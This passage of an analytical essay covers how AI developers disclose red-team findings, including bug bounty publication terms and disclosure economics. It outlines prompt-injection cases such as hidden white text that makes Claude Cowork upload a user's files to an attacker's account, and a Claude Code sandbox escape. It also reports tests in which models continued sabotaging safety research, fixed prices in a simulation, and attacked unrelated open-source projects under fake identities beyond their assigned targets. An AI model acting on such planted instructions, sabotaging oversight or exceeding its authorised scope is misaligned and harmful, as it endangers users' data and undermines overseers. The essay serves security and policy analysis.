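| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (made-up facts) | 1 | 6 |

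Harmful output has the most exclusions, but hallucination and jailbreaking have the highest exclusion rates, at 86% and 73%. Vendors were most willing to accept a flaw when the policy described it by its result, such as a stranger reading someone's data. Eight vendors explained exclusions by saying the problem had no demonstrable impact, seven said it was expected behaviour, and five said reports were hard to reproduce. Only two said they couldn't patch the problem.

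Several of these reasons make sense for a bounty, since paying for every false statement by a chatbot would soon exhaust the programme's budget. But the exclusions also limit what the public can learn, because an out-of-scope report doesn't enter the process that leads to a fix, an identifying number and a notice. Piao and colleagues found that discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the publicly reported incidents they matched to these vendors, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such problems.

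The study ends in August 2025, and some of the policies have since changed. OpenAI, for example, now pays for reports of certain prompt injections. Piao and colleagues didn't examine red teaming and couldn't see the terms of private bounties, so their figures cover the kinds of reports companies agree to accept from outsiders, not the problems companies already know about.

### What finders may publish

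Bug bounties usually restrict what finders can publish. The restrictions differ a lot, even within the same company.

| Programme | What it is for | What the finder may publish |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security flaws | Flaws in its software and systems | Details after a fix or sufficient mitigation, on a timeline agreed with OpenAI |
| OpenAI, biology | Jailbreaks that work across a set of dangerous biology questions | Nothing that the confidentiality agreement covers |
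| Anthropic, public bounty | Flaws in its code and infrastructure | Details after written confirmation from Anthropic |
| Anthropic, weapons jailbreaks | Jailbreaks on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Nothing without express consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, hacking jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that unlock hacking help from Fable 5 | Findings, once the timing is agreed with Anthropic |
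| Microsoft | Flaws in eligible products, including Copilot | An outline after the fix, and exploit details 30 days later |

The strictest terms apply to jailbreaks that could help someone make a weapon. OpenAI (2026) turned its biology bounty into a permanent private programme in July and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Participants must apply and sign a confidentiality agreement. In the April version, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, the agreement covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications", so participants apparently couldn't even say that they had broken the model or that OpenAI had rejected their report.

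Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Anthropic's equivalent programme covers jailbreaks "(even resolved ones)". They also find it unclear whether participants in either company's programme could warn another developer whose model fails in the same way. They would let finders describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay, and let them tell governments and other affected developers straight away.

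Anthropic has looser rules for jailbreaks that help with hacking. Anyone can submit one without signing an agreement, and can also report it to other companies, though Anthropic doesn't pay for submissions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, because Anthropic set up this channel after the US government had reportedly forced it to suspend access to Fable 5. They may be right, but another possible reason is that a leaked recipe for a biological weapon would be harder to contain than most hacking techniques.

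Under its public bounty, Anthropic "fully" supports the right to disclose flaws, but it asks finders not to reveal even that a flaw exists until it has given written confirmation. The terms set no deadline for this confirmation, although they refer finders to the disclosure guidelines of HackerOne, the platform that hosts the bounty. Finders may report similar flaws to other companies. The bounty does not cover jailbreaks, which go to a separate email address.

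Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines*, updated in November 2026, are the most detailed. Suppose a researcher reports the hostile email in March and Microsoft fixes the problem on 1 September. The researcher could then describe the attack in outline, and could publish the email itself in October. Before the fix, the researcher couldn't even include the finding in a paper under review. If the researcher gave Microsoft a June deadline, they would lose the bounty. Microsoft also gets a permanent licence to use the report, including in its marketing.

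These terms work reasonably well if Microsoft fixes the flaw. If it decides not to, the 30 days never start, and the bounty terms set no other date when the researcher may publish and keep the money. Barton-Cooper and Gleave contrast arrangements like this with the older norm, under which researchers stayed silent for a few months and could then publish.

Microsoft pays up to $30,000 for a critical case of inference manipulation, the category that seems to fit the hostile email, and nothing for a moderate one. Google's AI bounty excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment problems, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, though Google encourages people to report them in other ways. So someone with a Gemini jailbreak has no bounty to lose by publishing it. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the reporting buttons inside Google's product,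 they got no acknowledgement and could flag a single bad answer but not describe a method.

### Claude Cowork

Two outsiders published accounts of a flaw in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for everyday office tasks, so its history is unusually well documented. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a sealed-off computer inside the user's own, which blocks most internet connections. The virtual machine can still reach Anthropic's servers, where an attacker can also have an account.

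Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, had noticed this in Claude's chat product before Cowork existed. *Claude Pirate*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes a document with hidden instructions that make Claude save the user's last conversation to a file and upload it with the attacker's access key, so that it appears in the attacker's account. The attack worked on his first attempt, but Claude then kept refusing until he surrounded the malicious code with harmless lines. He didn't publish the exact text.

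Rehberger reported the flaw on 25 October 2025. Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope, because it considered the flaw a model safety issue. Rehberger published his account, and on 30 October Anthropic told him that such flaws were in scope and that it had made a process error. SecurityWeek also reports that Anthropic reversed its position after he published.

Anthropic launched Cowork in January 2026 as a research preview. Two days later, PromptArmor, a company that sells monitoring of AI products, showed in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that an attacker could steal files from it by the same route. PromptArmor gave Cowork a folder of property documents and a Word file disguised as instructions for analysing them. The attacker's instructions were hidden in the file in one-point white text. Cowork uploaded a loan estimate containing partial social security numbers to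 the attacker's account without asking for approval. The demonstration used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, but PromptArmor also got the stronger Opus 4.5 to leak customer records in a different test.

Anthropic therefore knew of the underlying weakness at least ten weeks before it launched Cowork. PromptArmor says Anthropic had acknowledged the flaw but not fixed it. PromptArmor doesn't mention sending Anthropic a private report of its own, and says it published because Anthropic had left users to protect themselves. Anthropic had told users to watch for suspicious actions and keep sensitive files away from Cowork, while promoting Cowork as a way to organise their desktops. After PromptArmor published, Anthropic said it was updating the virtual machine (Apostol, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*).

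This case weakens the argument that AI flaws have no fix. Nobody knows how to stop a model from ever obeying hidden text, but the upload was a more ordinary problem. In October, Rehberger had suggested letting the sandbox contact only the logged-in user's account. Anthropic's first response treated the whole attack as a model safety issue, so the upload was ruled out of scope too, even though it could be fixed.

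Willison (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, describes a similar leak in a Microsoft product with almost the same name. The agent could email the user's inbox without approval. When the user opened one of those emails, images in it could pass download links for private files to an attacker.

### Known but unpublished problems

The best evidence that in-house teams find flaws they don't announce comes from outsiders who happen to find the same flaws. In April 2026, security researcher Aonan Guan reported a way to escape Claude Code's sandbox. The Register's *Even Claude agrees* says that Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate of an internal finding, which it had fixed on 31 March, three days before Guan's report. The public learned of the internal finding only because Guan found the flaw too. Anthropic said the code change was public and "anyone can view" it, but a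 customer would have had to read the code to learn about the problem. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Silently Fixed Claude Code Null-Byte Sandbox Escape* reports that the flaw had been there since October 2025 and could have let attackers steal developers' credentials.

Companies sometimes give only a vague indication of how many vulnerabilities they found. In a May 2025 report on its protections against weapons misuse, Anthropic wrote that its bounty and other red teaming had revealed "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks", and that it had effective remediations available.

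Companies sometimes give no sign that they have looked at a problem reported to them. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a jailbreak that worked for many kinds of harmful request, and included redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply, so he can't tell whether anyone read the report or fixed the problem.

A company may also know about an attack and not regard it as a flaw. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that Rehberger got Claude Code to run an attacker's program in up to 80% of attempts, starting from a request to summarise a web page. He used Opus 5 in auto mode, with the same safeguards that had stopped every attack in Anthropic's July browser test. Anthropic told him that the behaviour was working as designed. An internal list of unfixed flaws might therefore omit this attack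 despite its success rate.

These cases show that unpublished findings exist, but not how many. Readers could estimate the total from the number of notices only if they knew what share of its findings a company publishes. If a company published one in ten, five notices would suggest about 50 findings. A company that publishes only what outsiders report will have no notices about internal findings, however many flaws its red team has found.

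Companies could narrow the range without revealing any attacks by publishing how many outside reports duplicate internal findings. If 60 of 200 valid reports were duplicates, the red team would have already found about 30% of what outsiders discovered. Guan's report is one such duplicate, but one case isn't enough to estimate the percentage.

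## Reasons for withholding

A count of how many outside reports duplicate internal findings would not help an attacker, so security would be a poor reason to withhold it. Companies may have other reasons. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) discusses objections that fuller system cards would help attackers, expose the company to lawsuits, give competitors an advantage and take too much work. The paper mostly rejects these objections. Its authors want more disclosure and work at Red Hat, which sells open-source software. Two other reasons seem likely, although they are closer to conjecture. Testers may owe customers confidentiality, and a published test may stop being useful once developers train their models on it.

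### Helping attackers

In the early red-teaming exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, developers withheld findings they called "too sensitive". OpenAI gave a similar reason for keeping GPT-Red internal. Feffer and colleagues suggest that companies don't want to inspire attackers when the public can already use the model.

The strength of the reason depends on which part of the record a company would publish. An attacker would learn the following from the hostile email.

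| Item in the record | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|
| 1. Product and version | Where to aim, if the flaw is still open |
| 2. Safeguards in place | Which defences to practise against |
| 3. Method | A lot from the full text of the email, little from "hidden text in an email" |
| 4. Number of attempts | Nothing useful |
| 5. Success rate | Which product to choose and how many emails to send |
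| 6. Severity | Which flaws are worth the trouble |
| 7. Effort spent | Roughly what an attack would cost |
| 8. Fix | What to get around |
| 9. Result of the retest | Whether rewriting the email is worth a try |
| 10. What remains unfixed | A target if the entry is specific, little if it names only a class of attack |

Even Sidhpurwala and colleagues would keep secret an email that still works against the current version. The case for secrecy is much weaker for figures about a whole programme. If a company announced that its red team had found 300 flaws and its engineers had fixed 270, an attacker would still not know what the other 30 were. Information about untested areas is a bit more sensitive. If the email company admitted that nobody had tested the assistant's calendar, an attacker might start there, but customers could also disconnect the calendar until someone had tested it.

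Success rates are the hardest case. Suppose one assistant forwards the invoice in 2% of attempts and another in 12%. A criminal with 10,000 customers' addresses would expect about 200 invoices if those customers used the first product and 1,200 if they used the second, so published rates would show which product to attack. But the criminal could learn much the same by subscribing to both and running 100 tests on each. Most customers can't write the attack, so they depend on the published rate. Withholding it slows attackers somewhat, because testing takes time and might get their accounts closed, but it still seems to harm customers more than attackers.

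### Open design and closed exploits

Sidhpurwala and colleagues argue that openness improves security, as it did for open-source software. In their account, secrecy turned out to be a weak defence, while openness brought more scrutiny, more discovered flaws and faster fixes. Early critics of open-source software had warned that publishing code would help attackers.

The comparison with open-source software is only partly valid. Someone who finds a bug in open-source code can read the faulty line and propose a repair, but someone who finds a jailbreak in a commercial model usually can't see inside the model. An attacker may also get around the company's fix by rewording the prompt. If more people examined AI models, they would therefore find more flaws, but those flaws wouldn't necessarily be fixed sooner. The argument is stronger for the ordinary software around a model. For instance, an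 outsider who reported a flaw in Claude's file uploads also suggested a specific repair.

As a compromise, Sidhpurwala and colleagues would publish a system's design, evaluation methods, governance and general hazards. They would share red-team prompts, filter thresholds and instructions for getting around defences only through trusted channels. Their proposed system card gives each hazard an ID number, a probability and a description of the safeguards against it. For the hostile email, this approach would mean publishing the version, safeguards, success rate and fix, but not the email itself.

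Even a general description of an attack can help someone repeat it. In a hypothetical example from Sidhpurwala and colleagues, users trick a health chatbot into giving dangerous advice by asking about celebrity wellness trends. The developer strengthens a filter, changes the chatbot's instructions and publishes a note that describes the trick as "social/pop-culture framing". Anyone who reads the note could try the same idea on another company's chatbot. The risk is probably worth taking, because the other company can read the note too. The note is less helpful to the chatbot's own customers, since it gives no failure rate from before or after the fix, and the incident report it links to is internal.

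### Lawsuits and candour

Sidhpurwala and colleagues also mention that people may interpret a documented risk as negligence or unreliability. They offer no separate reply to this objection.

The email company shipped its assistant knowing that rewritten attack emails sometimes still worked. If a customer later lost an invoice this way, a published record would make it easy to show that the company had known. Publishing the retest results and the unfixed problems therefore carries the most legal risk, although customers need that information most. Publishing the number of attempts or the two days the tester spent carries little risk.

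Withholding a finding doesn't remove the legal risk, because the company still has a record of it, which a court may order the company to produce. A published warning might help the company, since a customer who had read it could have turned off automatic sending. But a cautious lawyer might still advise against publishing, because anyone can read a system card, while outsiders would probably see the internal record only after someone had sued.

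Publication could also affect what testers find. Feffer and colleagues cite Wood and Duggan's warning that treating a red team as an audit can reduce how much people share about possible vulnerabilities. A product manager who expects every finding to be published has a reason to steer testers away from the weakest part of the product. Publishing only totals would reduce this pressure but not remove it, because the manager would still want the number of severe unfixed flaws to be low.

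### Customers and competitors

Confidentiality probably explains why Mandiant didn't name the bank whose chatbot it tested, since a security consultancy that embarrassed its clients would lose business. It is a much weaker reason for a developer to withhold results from tests of its own products. Google's red team attacks only synthetic accounts, so its logs should contain few customer secrets. Where testers do see real data, the company could remove the names and still publish the counts. Removing names might not be enough if the product was built for only one or two clients, because a description of the product could identify them.

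The argument about competitors is stronger. Sidhpurwala and colleagues accept that companies have strong incentives to guard information about their models, data and infrastructure, and that a unique dataset can deserve protection. But they think the industry treats far too much as secret. In their view, a product's value now depends less on its basic design than on how well the company applies and refines it and whether customers trust it.

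Of the ten items in the record, the fix is the most likely to be a trade secret. A rival that learned exactly how Anthropic's probes detect planted instructions could copy them. Anthropic would lose an advantage, but the rival's customers would be safer, so Anthropic has a commercial reason to withhold the fix, not a public-interest one.

A rival could quote a success rate to customers, though the rate wouldn't help it build anything. Withholding the rate doesn't always stop a rival from publishing one, as when Anthropic published a failure rate for one of Google's Gemini models.

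### Tests that wear out

Models trained on a published set of attacks may learn to resist those attacks in particular, so that their scores improve more than their overall security. This probably explains why GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor much more against GPT-Red, which OpenAI uses in training, than on Gray Swan's benchmark. Preventing such overfitting would be a good reason to withhold attacks, though it is conjecture that developers have it in mind.

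One reason to withhold test prompts is that a model trained on them could pass the test without being safer. This reason still holds after the company fixes the flaw, unlike the concern that attackers could exploit it, so it could justify keeping the prompts private for years. It doesn't justify withholding the number of attempts, the success rate or the cost of a test, which a developer could publish without revealing any prompts.

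A developer could also publish part of the test. Suppose it has 400 attacks, picks 200 at random to publish and keeps the rest private. If a later model fails on 1% of the published attacks and 12% of the private ones, its developer has probably trained it on the published half. If the two rates are similar, the published half is still a useful test.

### The work of publishing

Engineers may see a detailed system card as an obstacle to rapid development, especially when they aren't sure a fix works. Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose that the software that builds and releases a product fill in the card automatically from records the company already keeps. The software could also block a release if a hazard had no mitigation status.

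That would work for about half of the hostile email's record, including the version, the safeguards, the number of attempts and the success rate. A person would still have to judge the severity, describe what remains unfixed and check the numbers. Being precise also has a real disadvantage, because a company that reports only "high frequency" is much less likely to need a correction like the one Anthropic made to its July results.

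Feffer and colleagues add that releasing all the data from an exercise could overwhelm readers. That is a reason to write a good summary, but not to leave out figures the red team already has, such as the tally in Microsoft's gender-bias case.

### Apples in a box

Economists have studied this problem in ordinary markets, where sellers know more than buyers about product quality. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains it with a box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and may say as little as he likes, but cannot lie. If he says nothing, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", the buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven".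 The seller can't gain by being vague, so he might as well state the exact number.

Grossman shows that this holds even for a monopolist whose customers buy from him only once. He chose that case because it gives the seller the strongest incentive to mislead.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product and can hide any of them but can't misreport them. Buyers assume that whatever he withholds is unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman's best strategy is to disclose everything.

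The same reasoning applies to failure rates. Suppose five developers sell email assistants that fail in 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of attacks. Buyers know these five rates but not which developer has which. Publishing is free, nobody can lie, and buyers assume that a silent developer has the average rate of those still silent. A developer publishes if its own rate is lower than that average.

| Round | Still silent | Rate buyers assume | Who publishes next |
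|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% | 15.4% | 2%, 5% and 10% |
| 2 | 20%, 40% | 30% | 20% |
| 3 | 40% | 40% | Nobody |

Each time the better developers publish, the average among those still silent gets worse, which gives the next-best developer a reason to publish. Economists call this unravelling. The worst developer gains nothing by staying silent, because buyers can work out its rate by elimination.

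In this market, customers would learn as much from a missing failure rate as from a published one. In practice, AI developers omit many rates that customers cannot infer, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong.

### When publishing has a cost

Verrecchia's review *Essays on Disclosure* (2001) describes his 1983 result that if disclosure is costly, firms reveal favourable information and withhold unfavourable information, even though investors understand what they are doing.

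Suppose publishing hurts each of the five developers as much as having buyers believe its failure rate is 12 percentage points higher. If none has published yet, the 2% developer still publishes, because buyers would otherwise assume 15.4% and it gains 13.4 points. The average of the silent developers rises to 18.75%, so the 5% developer publishes, and then the 10% developer does too. Buyers now assume 30% for the remaining two. The 20% developer would gain only 10 points by publishing, less than the 12 it would lose, so it stays silent. Buyers therefore overestimate its failure rate and underestimate that of the 40% developer.

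If disclosure cost 14 points, even the best developer would have no reason to start. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) summarises Verrecchia's work as showing that a higher fixed cost raises how favourable information must be before a firm will disclose it. More precise information lowers this threshold, because withholding it does the firm more harm. A red team that has tested an assistant with ten emails is therefore under less pressure to publish than one that has used 10,000.

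AI developers face costs of this kind, including legal risk, preparation and help to rivals. Their size is a guess, but they look small for publishing totals and budgets, and much larger for publishing a list of unfixed problems. Verrecchia also notes that the costs of revealing commercially sensitive information can fade, so a firm may delay publishing it instead of withholding it for good. This fits a working exploit, which becomes safer to publish once customers have the fix, but not totals from years ago, such as the count of findings that Microsoft's lessons paper omits.

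### Doubt about whether anyone measured

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, which would affect a firm's share price but not its future earnings. One explanation, in Verrecchia's account of this research, is that outsiders can't be sure the manager has the information.

Suppose there are five more developers with the same spread of failure rates, but they have never measured them and so have nothing to publish. Buyers can't tell these developers from those withholding their results. The developers with measured rates of 2%, 5% and 10% still publish. The silent group now contains the five untested developers and the two with measured rates of 20% and 40%, and its average failure rate is 19.6%. The 20% developer is slightly better off staying silent, so unravelling stops. The 40% developer benefits much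 more, because buyers think its product is about twice as safe as it is. An untested product that fails only 2% of the time looks roughly ten times worse than it is.

Buyers can't always tell whether an AI developer has measured a failure rate. Microsoft has a measurement team, so buyers can reasonably assume that it has some failure rates, but not that it has one for a particular Copilot after a particular fix. A small company may have measured nothing. A developer could remove the doubt by stating that it had measured a rate and decided not to publish it, but buyers would then know that it was withholding a result.

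### Claims that buyers can't check or compare

Unravelling also requires statements that buyers can verify. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check, with a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", which nobody can check because "best" has no clear meaning. Google's claim of "increased resistance to prompt injections" in its Gemini 3 card is closer to the doctor's claim. Verrecchia reports that economists usually justify assuming honesty by pointing to the lawsuits and damaged careers that dishonesty can bring. Legal risk may therefore discourage developers from publishing but make the figures they do publish more believable.

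Sidhpurwala and colleagues say differences in metrics and risk categories make it "exceedingly difficult" to compare AI vendors. A developer with a 2% failure rate gains less from publishing it if buyers can't tell whether it is better than a rival's 10%.

Long documents create another difficulty. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a limited number of facts, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. If a launch announcement gives three of ten failure rates, say 0%, 0.5% and 2%, a sceptical buyer should assume that the other seven are 2% or worse. Readers can check this in full system cards, but these can run to more than 200 pages, and many buyers will see only the announcement.

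Grossman suggests a warranty for cases where quality is too expensive to verify. A carmaker can't easily prove that it builds good engines, but it can promise to pay for breakdowns, and buyers should be suspicious if the promise is incomplete. An AI developer could similarly promise to cover losses from prompt injection. However, Grossman assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the seller's quality. The chance of a loss from prompt injection, such as a lost invoice, also depends on the customer's own filters and on which accounts the customer has connected. The customer might also never notice the loss.

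### Buyers who don't punish silence

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the theory in an experiment. One player had private information and chose whether to reveal it to another. Players tended to reveal good news and hide bad news, as the theory predicts for a seller who expects hiding it to work. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. On average, the players who hid information had correctly predicted how receivers would react.

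*The Dog that Did Not Bark* makes a similar argument about share prices. If investors treat silence as better news than it is, firms face less pressure to disclose and do so less often.

If buyers were trusting enough, unravelling could even reverse. Suppose the 2%, 5% and 10% developers have published, and buyers assume that silent products are about as good as the published average of 5.7%. The 10% developer would do better to stop publishing. The published average would then fall to 3.5%, so the 5% developer would stop too. Only the 2% developer would still publish, and it would gain nothing by doing so, because buyers would assume the silent products were about as good as its own.

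The idea that AI customers behave this way is conjecture. Large companies buy software repeatedly and employ people to ask vendors difficult questions, which should make them more sceptical than players in a laboratory. But they may get very little of the feedback that helped those players. Attacks such as the memory poisoning that Microsoft described can go unnoticed, so a customer could keep trusting a vulnerable product for months.

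The theory that developers with good results have more reason to publish fits the record only loosely. Consistent with it, Anthropic publishes the most failure rates and did better than OpenAI on Gray Swan's benchmark. But both companies also published unflattering results. Anthropic published the stronger attacker's results against Opus 5, and OpenAI published GPT-5.5's lower robustness score.

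## Marketing and reputation as reasons for publishing

Publishing a failure rate can bring a developer customers or influence almost regardless of how high the rate is, which may be part of why companies publish unflattering results. In the economists' models, by contrast, a developer gains nothing by publishing a bad failure rate.

### What a developer can gain

The most obvious gain from publishing is sales. In its blog post *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem*, the market research firm Forrester names lack of trust as a major obstacle to businesses adopting AI. A vendor that describes an attack on its own platform shows cautious customers that it noticed the attack, stopped it and added protections.

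Publishing probably helps with recruitment too. Papers on lessons from red teaming name the staff who wrote them, and a security researcher choosing an employer can read them to see what the work involves. This is conjecture, because developers don't give recruitment as a reason for publishing.

Influence over standards is a better-supported reason for publishing. In June 2024, Anthropic published an overview of four approaches to red teaming. Lazzaro's *Anthropic calls for AI red teaming to be standardized* (2024) reports that the overview ended with policy recommendations, such as funding third-party tests and tying releases to the results. At the time, a US executive order required some developers to share red-team results with the government, and NIST had not yet written the testing standards the order called for. A company whose own methods become the standard already complies with it,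 while its competitors have to adapt. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company was working with industry partners on a common rating system for jailbreaks. Anthropic had published its own draft scale that July.

Forrester also thinks voluntary reporting lets companies show policymakers that they can regulate themselves. It is uncertain how much goodwill this earns. Anthropic released a system card of more than 300 pages with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, and a US export control directive soon led the company to shut down both models.

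Finally, a warning about a model's dangers draws attention to its power. Anthropic reported a "striking leap" in benchmark scores in the abstract of its April card for Mythos Preview. The first of seven points in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra is that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This is alarming, but it also advertises Astra to anyone who wants a model that is good at security work. A delay can also help promote a model. In Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says the company's new standard for safety is why Astra took a while, "but we think it'll be worth the wait".

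The public can benefit from the same publications.

| Publication | What the developer gains | What the public gains |
|---|---|---|
| Account of a real attack on its platform | Evidence for customers that it catches attackers | Information about attackers that only the platform's owner can see |
| Overview of its red-team methods | Influence over standards | Methods that smaller companies can copy |
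| Warning about a model's hacking ability | Attention to the model's power | Time to patch vulnerable software |
| Failure rates with and without safeguards | Evidence that its safeguards work | A warning for developers who use the model without them |

A selfish motive doesn't make a finding false or useless. It is a reason to check what the company left out.

### Intelligence or advertising

Security professionals have had much the same argument about threat research, the reports in which AI vendors describe how real attackers used or abused their products. According to Forrester, the security community complained for years that companies hid their breaches, but when AI vendors began publishing, some professionals treated the reports as a chance to learn while others dismissed them as marketing noise. Anthropic's report on attackers who used AI agents with little human involvement is one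 of Forrester's main examples.

Forrester accepts that the reports are marketing but thinks dismissing them is a mistake. Defenders learned from them, for example, that attackers mostly use AI to speed up familiar methods such as phishing, and rarely to invent new ones. A security team can use that to decide where to spend its budget. Forrester also suggests basing red-team exercises on the incidents in the reports, and showing the reports to a company's board to get funding for defences.

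The sceptics have a stronger case than Forrester allows. Forrester argues that the reports are valuable because only the AI provider can see the attacks. But this also means outsiders can't check whether the provider has exaggerated how capable the attackers were or how well it responded. Forrester objects to holding AI vendors to the standards of the top security firms. Those firms usually list technical traces, such as the addresses an attacker used, so that other companies can search their own systems for the same intruder. A report without such traces can still warn defenders about a method, but it gives them much less to check. Forrester also has an interest here, since its post ends by inviting clients to book a session on its AI research.

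Both sides could be right about the same report. A security team could reasonably test its defences against the method it describes and ignore the vendor's account of how quickly it responded.

### Regressions in the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card

The Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS), part of the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared Anthropic's June system card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the card overstates how far outsiders can verify its results and understates how serious the safety regressions are. It also reports that Anthropic disclosed these regressions "quietly beneath a reassuring headline", a charge that fits some of its three examples better than others.

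The first is self-harm. In the card's executive summary, Anthropic admits "some regressions" in how the model responds to people discussing suicide and self-harm, but says that updates to the standing instructions on claude.ai, its consumer chat service, largely dealt with them. In long simulated conversations without those instructions, Mythos 5 responded appropriately 54% of the time, compared with 70% for Mythos Preview. The margins of error are 14 and 13 percentage points, so chance could explain this gap. Chance is less likely to explain the gap with Sonnet 4.6, an older model that scored 74%. With the instructions, Fable 5 scored 96%, better than any earlier model in the comparison.

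"Quietly" seems unfair for this example, because the regression is in the summary. But the reassurance applies only to claude.ai users. A company that builds a companionship app on Anthropic's API doesn't get those instructions and would have to write its own. It would also need the 54% figure, which is on page 79.

CAISS has a stronger case on prompt injection. In the summary, Anthropic highlights Mythos 5's record result on the outside benchmark that the company later retired because its models already did so well on it. It also cites the coding and computer-use tests, where Mythos 5 came between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, but not the browser test, where Mythos 5 did worst of the three. With the safeguards in use at the time, browser attacks succeeded in 6.5% of attempts against Mythos 5, compared with 2.0% for Mythos Preview and 0.5% for Opus 4.8.

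Anthropic openly reports this regression beside the table. But a few pages earlier, it calls Fable 5 its "most robust generally-available model" against prompt injection. That is hard to reconcile with the model's browser failure rate, which was 13 times that of Opus 4.8, another generally available model. Anthropic had developed new safeguards that stopped every attack in the test and planned to deploy them, but had not yet done so.

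The third example comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release. Simula reports that Mythos 5 is about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. The rates were 14% for Mythos 5 and 2% for Mythos Preview, but AISI had given each model the record of a task in which it had supposedly already begun sabotaging the research, and measured how often it continued. Mythos 5 never sabotaged anything when it started from scratch. It also partly refused to help with safety research less often than the older models, in 7.2% of cases compared with 14.6% to 18.1%.

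Simula's article omits the condition, which makes the finding sound far worse than it is. But Anthropic doesn't mention the finding in its executive summary. It reports it among the key findings on page 100, where it says it doesn't consider the behaviour "fully novel or actively dangerous". AISI was more concerned and called the increase "noteworthy", because a model might begin misbehaving for some other reason and then continue.

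CAISS does credit Anthropic with disclosing more than OpenAI and Google about how its models compare with competitors' and about test material that leaked into training data. It also found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5, so it regards the problem as common across the industry.

### A thousand hours of testing

Anthropic's launch announcement is much more positive than the card. In it, Anthropic reports that misaligned behaviour was "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8", and doesn't mention the self-harm results or the browser test. It also omits a finding by Andon Labs, which had Fable 5 run a simulated vending machine business. Fable 5 was the only one of the three competing models to start price-fixing, and it did so after describing price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation".

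The announcement's claim about jailbreaks is more misleading. Anthropic says it ran an outside bug bounty "that produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing", meaning none that work across many harmful tasks. A reader would naturally assume that testers spent those hours attacking Fable 5.

According to the card, most of the attempts targeted Opus 4.8. Anthropic ran a public competition against that model, with safeguards similar to Fable 5's, and it drew about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimated at "on the order of 1,000 hours". The private competition against Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, about 2% of the combined total. By that estimate, attempts in the public competition averaged 36 seconds each, and participants couldn't automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after the safeguards blocked them.

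The public competition produced two jailbreaks that each worked on only one task. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, found another that got Opus 4.8 to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser despite the Fable 5 safeguards. Adapting it to the launch version took five days. These jailbreaks don't contradict the announcement, which refers only to universal jailbreaks and to Anthropic's "production system". But a customer deciding how far to trust the safeguards would learn much more from the Firefox case than from the thousand-hour figure.

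In its launch announcement, Anthropic did acknowledge that AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak of the safeguards in a short testing period, and that preventing such jailbreaks completely is probably impossible.

The announcement also omits a safeguard that the card describes. It lists three filters, for hacking, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model, and in it Anthropic promises to tell users when a filter passes their request to an older model. The card describes a fourth filter, for requests that could speed up the development of competing AI systems. CAISS objected that this filter originally made the model perform worse without users being told. Two days after launch, Anthropic changed the filter so that it too passes requests to an Opus model, and recorded the change in the card.

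### Independent findings about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI faced a similar charge in September. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Gooding writes that OpenAI's launch announcement leaves out independent findings that cast doubt on its portrayal of the model as far better behaved. Gooding works for Socket, which sells protection against supply chain attacks, but she is careful about the limits of the tests.

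OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, relies mainly on one test as evidence of good behaviour. The test is based on an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI gave its models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and checked whether they went beyond the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none.

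AISI ran a similar test, with a less reassuring result. According to Gooding, it gave Astra difficult simulated hacking tasks with internet access available. In 60 of 499 runs, about 12%, Astra attacked simulated open-source projects unrelated to its assignment. It wrote malicious code contributions and invented fake identities to deceive the projects' developers. When AISI explicitly banned internet access, this happened in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often recognised that the environment might be simulated, so it might behave better in a real one.

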